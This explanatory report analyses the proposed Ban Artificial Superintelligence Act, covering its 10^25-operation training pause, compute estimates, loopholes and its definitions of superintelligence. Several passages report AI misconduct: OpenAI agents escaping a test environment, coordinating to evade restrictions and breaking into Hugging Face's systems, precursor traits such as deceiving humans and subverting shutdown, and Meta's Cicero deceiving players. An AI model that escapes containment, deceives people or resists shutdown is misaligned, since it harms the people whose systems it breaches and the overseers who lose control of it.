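# The Advanced-AI Pause and the Department of Artificial Intelligence in the Sanders–Casar Bill

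## The bill, its origins and its status in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States Congress on 23 September 2026. The bill would ban building artificial superintelligence, meaning roughly an AI system that outperforms people at most mental work, or one that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also stop work on the most heavily trained AI systems below that level until a new federal department exists and has written safety rules for them. The bill has not become law, and it will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Sanders plans to try again in the new Congress.

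Sanders is an independent who usually votes with the Democrats and has run for president twice. Casar, a Democrat, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the organised left wing of his party in the House of Representatives. AI had become one of Sanders's main subjects well before September. In June he introduced a bill to create a publicly owned investment fund, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

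### What the bill would do

The pause would temporarily halt the development of advanced AI systems. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines these as systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. The halt would start immediately and last until the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules.

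The Department of Artificial Intelligence would have Cabinet rank, like Defense or the Treasury, and an Advisory Board of AI experts would give it scientific and technical advice. Companies would have to send the Department their plans before developing a system and get its approval before releasing one to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Once the pause ended, any company building or selling advanced AI would also need a charter, a federal permission from the Department.

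The permanent ban covers artificial superintelligence and any system with at least one of six "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans or modify its own functions. The sponsors treat these characteristics as signs that superintelligence is getting close.

People who break the law could in some cases go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors also announced forced dissolution for companies, which they call the "corporate death penalty."

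Abroad, the Department would work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence.

### Training compute and frontier models

The 10^25 figure is an amount of training compute, which is the total number of multiplications and additions used to train an AI model. A model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists mainly of a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. A computer runs text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters so that the prediction would have been slightly better. It repeats this over trillions of words, and each adjustment takes a great many operations.

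For language models, engineers use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

A token is a word or part of a word in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the bill's threshold of 10^25. A single AI chip doing 400 trillion useful operations a second would need roughly 800 years to reach that threshold. Ten thousand chips would need about a month, so this training happens in data centers, which are large buildings full of such chips.

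Training compute appeals to legislators because developers have to reserve chips in advance and can therefore estimate it before training starts. This allows a rule to apply to a model that does not exist yet. However, compute measures the resources used to train a model and only indirectly indicates the model's ability.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given moment, so a model loses the label as better ones appear. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and these are the "frontier labs" that Sanders and Casar mostly have in mind.

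### From data centers to the models themselves

Sanders's first attempt of 2026 to slow AI down was the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214, which he introduced on 25 March. It would halt the construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, according to the official text of the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026). Sanders presented the plan with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York. He told reporters he feared Congress was "totally unprepared for the magnitude of the changes" under way, as Noor reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. A House version, H.R. 9442, followed on 24 June and went to the committees on Energy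 and Commerce and on Foreign Affairs, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

Like the March bill, the September bill would have the government stop the activity first and write the rules during the pause. Both bills also cite the AI industry's own warnings. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) lists, among the March bill's opening findings, Elon Musk's remark that AI is akin to "summoning the demon" and a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

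The target changed from data center construction to AI training. A moratorium on new construction lets owners of existing data centers train whatever they like, and a company with enough chips already installed could continue for some time. A pause on training applies to that company from the first day.

In July 2026, between the two bills, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test environment escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps, for instance by writing and running code.) The incident gave the sponsors their best supporting example. Their fullest account of it is in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release issued by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office on 3 September. According to the release, more than 1,000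 agents found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. The release also says that Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged break-ins by their own systems.

Companies that train frontier models had admitted that their software entered other companies' computers without anyone telling it to. In OpenAI's case, nobody at the company noticed for days, if the bill's sponsors have the timing right. Phrases in the sponsors' press release such as "escaping human control" are their interpretation of these events, but the admissions gave supporters of a pause actual incidents to cite. Before July, they had to argue mostly from what future systems might do.

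### The two September documents

Sanders and Casar went public twice in September, and people often mix up what they published.

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September. Some outlets, including MeriTalk, reported that Sanders had introduced it that day, but his office called it "forthcoming legislation" and included only a one-page summary with the press release. The summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, outlines the plan's five parts: a ban, a pause, a Cabinet-level agency with an advisory board, penalties, and an international policy that includes export controls. It does not define advanced AI, so a company could not tell from it whether the pause would apply to them. It also does not mention charters.

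OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI about as capable as a person at most kinds of work. Sanders wrote on X that if the companies' leaders admit they are losing control of their technology, it is irresponsible to let them "make these products even more advanced", according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), which also noted the coincidence of dates. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a much milder proposal that Thursday, the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. Common Dreams noted that companies would not have to follow the guidelines.

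The full text and the section-by-section summary came out on 23 September. They contain the 10^25 threshold, the charters and the name of the Department, and they word the permanent ban differently from the earlier one-page summary. The one-page summary counted a system as superintelligence if it could "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. In the full text, as Stan paraphrases it, the system has to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. The earlier wording would have banned a system that was only as good as people at many things. Anyone who quotes the one-page summary as the bill will therefore misstate the ban's reach, probably by making it too wide.

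### The companies' promises to stop

The sponsors base much of their case for the pause on the companies' own statements, and the press release of 3 September quotes three companies. In 2025, Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely and safeguards were not in place. Anthropic committed in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the technology outpaced its guardrails. The sponsors argue that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honor its statement, and they present the bill as a way of holding the companies to their words.

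Quoting these promises is clever politics, because a company that has promised a pause cannot easily call one unthinkable, but it does not fully support this particular pause. All three promises, as the sponsors quote them, are conditional, and each company decides whether its condition has been met. The words "and/or" in Anthropic's promise would also let it hold back a finished model while continuing to train the next one. The bill's pause has no such condition. It would begin when the bill became law and apply to every developer above the threshold, including one whose safeguards were working well. The bill would therefore replace the companies' judgement about when to stop with that of Congress, on the premise that the time to stop has already come, rather than strictly enforce what they promised.

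The sponsors' evidence for that premise is the summer's break-ins. A company could answer that an agent getting out of a test environment is a security failure it can fix, and is less serious than the kind of danger its promise was about. The quoted fragments are too short to settle who is right, because the sponsors paraphrased the conditions around them instead of quoting the companies. The quotations may also be out of date, since companies revise these policies. Anthropic has revised its own several times since 2023, and Sanders's office did not address whether the sentence it quoted was still in force.

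At the unveiling, Casar said that voluntary commitments that rest on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call. A promise that a company can reinterpret or withdraw is a weak safeguard, however it is worded and even if the company meant it. That is a good argument for binding rules of some kind, but it doesn't settle whether those rules should begin with a general halt.

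### Status and prospects

The bill had no number when it was unveiled but is now S. 5493, according to the official text linked in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece by Del Schlangen in Reason. To become law, it would have to pass both chambers of Congress and be signed by the president. In September, with Republicans controlling both chambers, the Associated Press considered it unlikely to pass, noting that Congress had struggled to agree on far narrower AI rules.

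Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections of 3 November, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, as Franzen reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026). Most bills fail because a committee chair never schedules a hearing or a vote on them, and from January the chairs will be Democrats, as Bracy notes in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (2026). A bill from Sanders now has a realistic chance of a hearing, which it did not have before.

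Under the Senate's usual rules, ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, so the bill would need some Republican support to pass. President Trump also keeps his veto, as Revell points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (2026), and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. Trump's stated views are strongly at odds with the bill. In the week it was unveiled, he told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

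Shakeel Hashim of the publication Transformer predicted that a bill regulating frontier models would pass in the first months of 2027 and that Trump might even sign it, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Most ways of regulating frontier models, however, are milder than a pause.

Public opinion is a little ambiguous too. Voters approved 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers, a result Sanders called "an unmistakable message". But people vote against a data center near their town for many reasons unrelated to superintelligence, including electricity bills and noise. A more relevant Politico poll found that about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, as Giella reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). However, the poll measured worry rather than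 support for any particular remedy.

Casar seems to have concluded that a smaller bill might get further. In early November he posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. A day earlier METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in the research itself. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might attract Republican support.

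It is unclear how such a ban would work. When the interviewer asked, Casar referred to the larger bill. Reason notes that the larger bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. The closest it comes to a definition is the first item on its list of precursor characteristics, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. If the skinny bill borrowed that language, it would include the most contested part of the original, since the sponsors said in September that today's models can automate research. The skinny bill would presumably drop the general pause, and perhaps the Department as well.

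On Wednesday 2 December (Curi, *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, 2026), Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency and again called for both the pause and the ban. He allowed that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry." Gioino notes in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026) that the declaration had no legal force, because only the president can declare a national emergency. Gioino reads the speech as a preview of 2027, when Sanders will try again with a Senate majority behind him.

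The current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027, and any bills it has not passed will lapse then, including S. 5493 and the data-center bills. Sanders and Casar would then need to introduce a new bill, which would get a new number, go through committee again and need to collect its cosponsors again. They could change the text, including the threshold, the conditions for ending the pause and the powers of the Department.

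## Which systems the pause would cover and when it would start

The pause would begin as soon as the bill became law. It would not require an accident or an agency's finding that a particular model was dangerous.

American regulators usually need a reason to stop a product that is already in use. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two of the aircraft crashed. The pause is closer to drug law, under which a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. But a drug company can run trials and apply whenever it is ready, while an AI company would have nowhere to apply on the first day of the pause because the Department would not exist yet.

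The pause would not require a finding that a model is dangerous. If it did, the agency would need evidence held mostly by the developer, and the developer could keep training while the two sides argued in court. But without such a finding, the pause would treat careful and careless companies alike. Who has to stop would depend on the definition of a covered system, which is a single number.

An immediate start would also give companies a reason to rush training runs before the bill passed. Congress takes weeks or months to pass a bill, so developers would have warning. With 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, a company could reach 10^25 operations in about three days. A run fifty times larger would take about five months, so a company would have to start it early. Congress could not punish anyone for those runs, because the Constitution forbids criminal penalties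 for acts that were legal at the time, but it could still restrict what companies did with the finished models.

Some training runs would be under way on the day the pause starts. If the definition counts only training already done, a model that has used 8 × 10^24 operations by then is not yet an advanced AI system, and its developer could presumably keep training it until just short of 10^25 operations. A stricter rule would cover any run that the developer planned to take past 10^25, but the government would then have to prove what the developer had planned.

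### What would have to stop

This description of the pause's scope is based on the sponsors' summary and press reports. A court would apply the statute's definitions, and the scope would depend heavily on how the statute defines "develop".

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a temporary pause on "development of the most advanced AI systems". On any reading of that phrase, the pause would forbid training a new model from scratch with 10^25 operations or more.

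It is harder to tell whether the pause would cover further training of existing models. Companies keep training a model after they release it, to correct errors or to stop users from tricking it into giving dangerous help. Customers also fine-tune models, training them further for their own work. These jobs usually take little computation. Fine-tuning a model of 405 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of a hospital's records would take about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, roughly a forty-thousandth of the threshold.

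The summary defines an advanced AI system as one trained with 10^25 or more operations, which fits counting all the training a system has ever had better than counting only new training. If all training counts, a hospital's retrained version of an advanced AI system is also an advanced AI system, so the hospital has to wait for the Department. Safety repairs would stop too, unless the bill exempts them. If only new training counts, the hospital can go ahead, but a frontier lab could also improve its flagship system in steps of 9 × 10^24 operations.

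The European Commission faced a similar problem with the EU's AI law. Under its guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A rule like that would exempt the hospital, but it would also let frontier labs add a great deal of ability to a large model with less than a third of its original compute.

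Internal use of finished models would probably remain legal under the pause. The bill separately forbids anyone to "develop, possess, fund, or deploy" a system with precursor characteristics, and Reason notes that this includes internal deployment. When Congress lists several activities in one part of a law and only development in another, courts tend to assume that it left out the rest on purpose. So if the pause does mention only development, a lab could keep using its best model to write code and run research, with a large exception for models that have any of the precursor characteristics.

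The press accounts leave unclear whether a company could release a model during the pause if it had finished training it beforehand. Cappelletti writes that advanced systems "would then need federal approval before they could be deployed", where "then" means after the Department has made its rules. The approval requirement would therefore not have started, and releasing a model is not developing it in the ordinary sense of the word. On a literal reading, the company could sell the model during the pause without anyone's permission. The sponsors can hardly want that, and a sentence forbidding new releases would fix it if the bill does not already contain one.

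### What could continue

Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of the technology's potential for "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call. His claim holds for specialised models. ESM3, a protein-design model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the bill's 10^25 threshold. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took far less. University researchers rarely come near the threshold, and neither do most companies that train models for a single purpose, such as reading X-rays.

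It is less clear that the exemption covers the medical research people now expect from AI, because much of it relies on general-purpose models that read papers and plan experiments. Scientists could keep using existing models, subject to the precursor ban, but they would not get better models above the threshold until the pause ended.

Biological models trained with relatively little compute can still be harmful. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the threshold at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. ESM3 exceeded that lower threshold, but the pause would not cover models like it because its only threshold is 10^25.

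### Which models are above the line

A rule of thumb for training compute is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Meta released two models in 2024 that fall on either side of the line. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

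6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24

That is a little under two-thirds of the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens of training:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is nearly four times the threshold. Meta published the parameters of both models, so anyone with enough hardware can run them or train them further.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model far over the threshold.

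The most advanced systems of late 2026 were trained with far more than the threshold of 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold, to train the original GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold. It estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26, or fifty times the threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic generally don't publish the training compute of their flagship models, so outside estimates for them are rough, but it would be very surprising if any were below the threshold.

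The threshold has also become fairly cheap to cross. Reaching 10^25 takes about 7 million chip-hours at the speed assumed above. At an illustrative rental price of two dollars an hour, that costs $14 million, not counting salaries, failed runs and smaller experiments. The frontier labs are still the main target, but a well-funded start-up could reach the threshold too. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

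### The same number in other laws

The European Union's AI Act also uses a threshold of 10^25, but with much milder consequences. It presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", meaning that its failures could do harm across the whole EU market. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can keep training and selling the model while it meets these requirements. The developer can also argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can apply the label to a model below the threshold.

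Most American measures have used a figure ten times higher.

| Measure | Training compute | Main consequence above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | 10^25 | Development stops until the Department is staffed and has rules |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| Biden executive order (2023, revoked in January 2025) | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government |
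| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Safety reports for all; a published safety plan for the largest developers |
| S. 2938, from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal (proposed in 2025) | 10^26 | Participation in a federal testing programme before release |

S. 2938, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, also stems from a fear of superintelligence. The text on congress.wiki would give the Secretary of Energy 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, drawing on "empirical data, and lessons learned from the program". The bill's testing programme would also have to consider how to prevent or manage superintelligence, with "potential nationalization" among the options. S. 2938 would have the government study the models while companies went on building them, whereas the Sanders–Casar bill would stop the building first.

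A milder Republican proposal, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, takes three of its defined terms from California's law. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists them as "frontier developer", "large frontier developer" and "critical safety incident". Separating large developers from the rest lets legislators put the heaviest duties on companies that can afford them. The pause, as the sponsors' summary describes it, has no such tiers and requires every company it covers to stop.

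The sponsors seem to have taken a threshold that worked for reporting requirements and used it to trigger a halt. If the European threshold is a little too low, some developers write unnecessary reports, but the same error in the bill would force a company to abandon a model that may be no more capable than others already on sale. That is a reason to prefer 10^26 for a pause. Someone who thinks that one missed model could be catastrophic would reply that a lower threshold leaves a margin for error, which the next few years of AI progress will probably make useful. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would also spare fewer companies than the tenfold increase suggests, since Kumar and Manning expect between 45 and 148 models to exceed it by the end of 2028.

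### Training that the simple formula leaves out

The 6ND estimate covers pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now use a large share of their compute on a later stage, reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely. Models have become good at mathematics and long programming tasks this way. xAI reported in July 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining.

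If the bill counts only pretraining, then, it could miss half of the work on a model of that kind. Counting everything is better, but the arithmetic gets less tidy. Producing each token of an attempt takes about 2N operations, and training on it takes another 6N, so 8N in all. The 70-billion-parameter model above starts with 6.3 × 10^24 operations and has 3.7 × 10^24 left before the line:

(3.7 × 10^24) ÷ (8 × 7 × 10^10) ≈ 6.6 × 10^12

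Its developer could therefore train it on about 6.6 trillion tokens of its own attempts, nearly half as much text as in its original training, and stay below the threshold. If the law did not count the operations used to produce the attempts, the developer could train it on almost 9 trillion tokens.

To address this part of the problem, the bill's sponsors could copy either of two existing laws. California's law counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold. The EU's AI Act, in its preamble, also includes compute used to generate synthetic training data.

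### Running a model for longer

Training thresholds do not count the compute a model uses after training, but a model's performance depends partly on how long it runs. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it showed that the model solved more competition mathematics problems when it had more time to reason. A company can also run thousands of copies of a model on the same project. During the pause, a lab that could not train a larger model could use its chips to run its existing model for longer and in more copies, and so get more out of it.

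A pause on training new models would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face if the model behind OpenAI's agents was already finished. A pause that began years earlier would have prevented it, because the model would not have existed. Preventing similar incidents with models that labs already have would require rules on how companies run and contain those models.

### Small models that learn from large ones

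In distillation, a developer has a large model answer many questions and then trains a smaller model on the answers. The smaller model gains much of the large one's skill at a fraction of the cost. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them from its R1 reasoning model, to fine-tune several smaller open models. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on a range of mathematics and programming tests.

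Using a large model to write training text and then training a small model on it can take far less compute than the bill's threshold. Suppose a model with 405 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens of text. That takes about 8 × 10^23 operations, and training an 8-billion-parameter model on the text takes another 5 × 10^22. The total is less than a tenth of the 10^25 threshold, so the developer could proceed, even though the small model would get much of its ability from a large one that nobody could train during the pause.

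New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the version of its RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025. That version treated a distilled copy of a frontier model as a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The floor exempts students and hobbyists, but it would also miss most distillation, which costs less than that. The compute in the example above would cost little more than $1 million at $2 per chip-hour. A lower floor would cover more developers, many of them small, and the Department would struggle to find them all.

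### More ability for the same compute

Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given quality with fewer operations. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored higher than the original GPT-4 on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, using about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated training compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At that rate, a model that takes 8 × 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^25 in two years.

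The recent pace may be faster. According to Reason, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was being used in the research.

Models can also improve because a company uses more compute, so the estimate does not directly measure efficiency. But if AI is speeding up research in general, it is probably speeding up the search for better training methods too. If so, the most capable model a company can train below 10^25 is improving faster than the older estimates imply.

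This is a particular problem for the pause, because a company with idle chips and researchers would have a strong incentive to study efficiency through experiments too small for the pause to cover. Even at the older rate of progress, a year of such work would let it get nearly three times as much out of each operation. Some of that progress would probably slow, because methods that work on small models sometimes fail on large ones, and researchers could not check during the pause. Still, when the pause ended, the company could apply a year of improvements to a very large run all at once, and the jump in ability might be bigger than any the Department had prepared for.

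Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, instead calls for a pause on frontier "algorithmic progress" until security and alignment are ready, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. That pause would cover research that the compute threshold does not, but it would be much harder to enforce, since an algorithm can be a few lines of code or an idea that one researcher tells another.

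Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton who is sceptical of predictions of an intelligence explosion, also wants a different target. He thinks people can stay in control as long as the research process has enough points of oversight, but that fully autonomous self-improvement could undermine that control. He writes that this closed loop is arguably "a much more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds". It is probably more important, but whether it is more tractable is doubtful, because an inspector would need to see how a lab divides its daily work between people and machines, and a lab could keep one employee in the loop to approve everything.

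### Why use compute at all

Those inspection difficulties are a large part of the case for the bill's approach. Regulators can test what a model can do only after it is built, and the pause is meant to prevent it from being built, so the bill needs a measure that is available in advance, such as compute. Large training runs also leave evidence outside the company, because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and cloud providers keep records of who rented what. To train a model secretly at fifty times the threshold, a developer would have to hide a very large building or persuade many people to lie.

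Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds on similar grounds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but they recommend them as an initial filter to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny. They advise against using compute alone to decide what a developer must do about the risks. The EU's law roughly follows this advice, but the pause goes against it because a company above the threshold would have to stop regardless of what closer scrutiny found.

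The sponsors could reasonably answer that nobody in the federal government is ready to do the closer scrutiny yet, and that a crude rule is tolerable if it doesn't last long. The weaknesses described above grow with time. In the first few months, companies could make only limited gains from distillation and better algorithms, so the 10^25 threshold would hold back nearly all of the most capable new general-purpose models. After two or three years, it would still hold back large models, but smaller ones would be reaching the abilities that worried Congress.

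A long pause would therefore need a threshold that someone can adjust. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. According to Roll Call, the Department's rules would cover companies' development plans and approval before release, but its description doesn't mention a power to change the 10^25 threshold. If the bill fixes that threshold in statute and gives the Department no such power, lowering it would take another act of Congress.

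## The line between paused systems and permanently banned ones

A company with a paused system can keep its researchers and wait for the Department to eventually write rules, then apply to continue. A permanently banned system stays banned unless Congress repeals the law, and the sponsors want the Department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. If the permanent ban covers only machines that nobody has built, the pause is the bill's main effect on the AI industry. But if the ban also covers the models that frontier labs have now, very little work could resume when the pause ends.

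Some opponents of superintelligence want a ban that can end. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and strong public support for building it. The bill's sponsors describe no conditions for ending their ban. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the bill, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", according to Cappelletti, which is weaker than endorsing a permanent one.

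### The two definitions

The sponsors' one-page summary of 3 September and the bill text of 23 September each give two tests for superintelligence, and a system that meets either test is illegal. The right-hand column below is based on press paraphrases of the bill text.

| | Summary of 3 September | Text of 23 September, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people | "match or exceed" | exceed |
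| How widely | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | most domains or tasks |
| Systems that fall short but are easy to modify | included | not mentioned by Stan or Cappelletti |
| Second test | able to plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment, for example by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" | able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment |

Dropping "match" matters because a system that matches people across a broad range of tasks is roughly artificial general intelligence, the label that OpenAI's president thought might fit the company's Astra model. A prosecutor could have quoted him against OpenAI under the summary's wording, but under the later wording OpenAI could agree with him and still argue that Astra is legal because it equals people without exceeding them.

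The clause on easy modification may also have been removed, or the reporters may have left it out. Without it, a developer could stop just short of the line and let a customer cross it with some easy fine-tuning, but the clause would require a developer that publishes a model's parameters to predict what strangers could turn the model into.

Neither version, as published or reported, specifies which humans the system has to beat. The flagship models of 2026 can translate Finnish, write a working computer program and explain a tax treaty, none of which most adults can do. Today's models may already exceed an ordinary adult in most domains, but they don't exceed the best expert in each field. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030 and thinks it could happen as early as next year. Patel expects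 faster progress than most, but even on his account, Astra stays on the legal side for now if the standard is the best experts.

"Most domains or tasks" is also hard to count, because the share depends on how the domains are divided. Suppose a court recognises ten domains, and a model beats people at three of them: mathematics, programming and translation. That is 30%, well short of most. If an expert witness then splits mathematics and programming into five fields each, the same model wins in eleven of eighteen domains, or 61%.

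The philosopher Nick Bostrom avoided some of this trouble in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he defined the term as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Because of "greatly" and "virtually all", disputes about where one field ends and another begins rarely change whether a system qualifies. The bill, as reported, has neither qualifier. A legislator might prefer this lower threshold, because a ban that applies only when a system far exceeds people could come too late to enforce. But a lower threshold makes the standard of comparison and the list of domains matter more, and someone has to define both before a company can know whether it is breaking the law.

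The second test doesn't compare a system with people. A system could be worse than a teenager at most things and still fail it by being good enough at a few dangerous ones. But the system must "plan and execute", which probably excludes a protein-design program that only helps a human terrorist. The summary's phrase about undermining the US government would have set a much lower threshold, since a successful propaganda campaign can undermine a government without threatening humanity.

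Evaluators can't directly test whether a system could disempower humanity. They would have to measure component abilities, such as hacking, earning money or copying a model onto other computers, and then judge whether these add up to that power. Experts disagree about that inference today, and a statute won't resolve the disagreement. The models of late 2026 are easier to judge. OpenAI's agents broke into one company in July, which is far short of disempowering humanity, so the second test probably doesn't cover those models either.

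### The precursor characteristics

If the bill contained only these two tests, most existing models would be fairly safe from the permanent ban, provided that courts chose a demanding yardstick. The precursor characteristics change this. The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, according to Reason. Four of them, as the press and the sponsors have described them, are:

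- the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" the process of AI research and development
- the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers
- the ability to deceive humans
- the ability to modify its own functions

A fifth is probably resistance to being switched off. A 3 September statement from Sanders's office included systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" among the bill's targets, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*.

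The bill would make a system illegal if it displays even one of these precursor traits, though press accounts differ on this. Stan, working from the section-by-section summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. Reason, working from the bill itself, reports that no one may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one trait. Reason's account should prevail because the summary has no legal force and those four verbs describe a ban. Reason is hostile to the bill, but Gizmodo, summarising the statement from Sanders's office, also wrote that the bill would outlaw systems with dangerous abilities.

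The ban may not be permanent for every system. The one-page summary of 3 September assigned the new agency to supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities" and listed the destruction of superintelligence separately. If the full text keeps that division, a developer could train the dangerous capability out of a banned model and return it to the group of systems that are only paused.

The precursor ban also seems to have no minimum size. The pause starts at 10^25 operations, but Reason's account of the precursor clause mentions no threshold. Cicero, a program that Meta released in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy, used a language model with only 2.7 billion parameters. In one game, it arranged with Germany to move against England and then promised England its support. Read literally, the bill would forbid Cicero because it can deceive humans, while a much larger model without any of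 the six traits would only have to wait for the Department.

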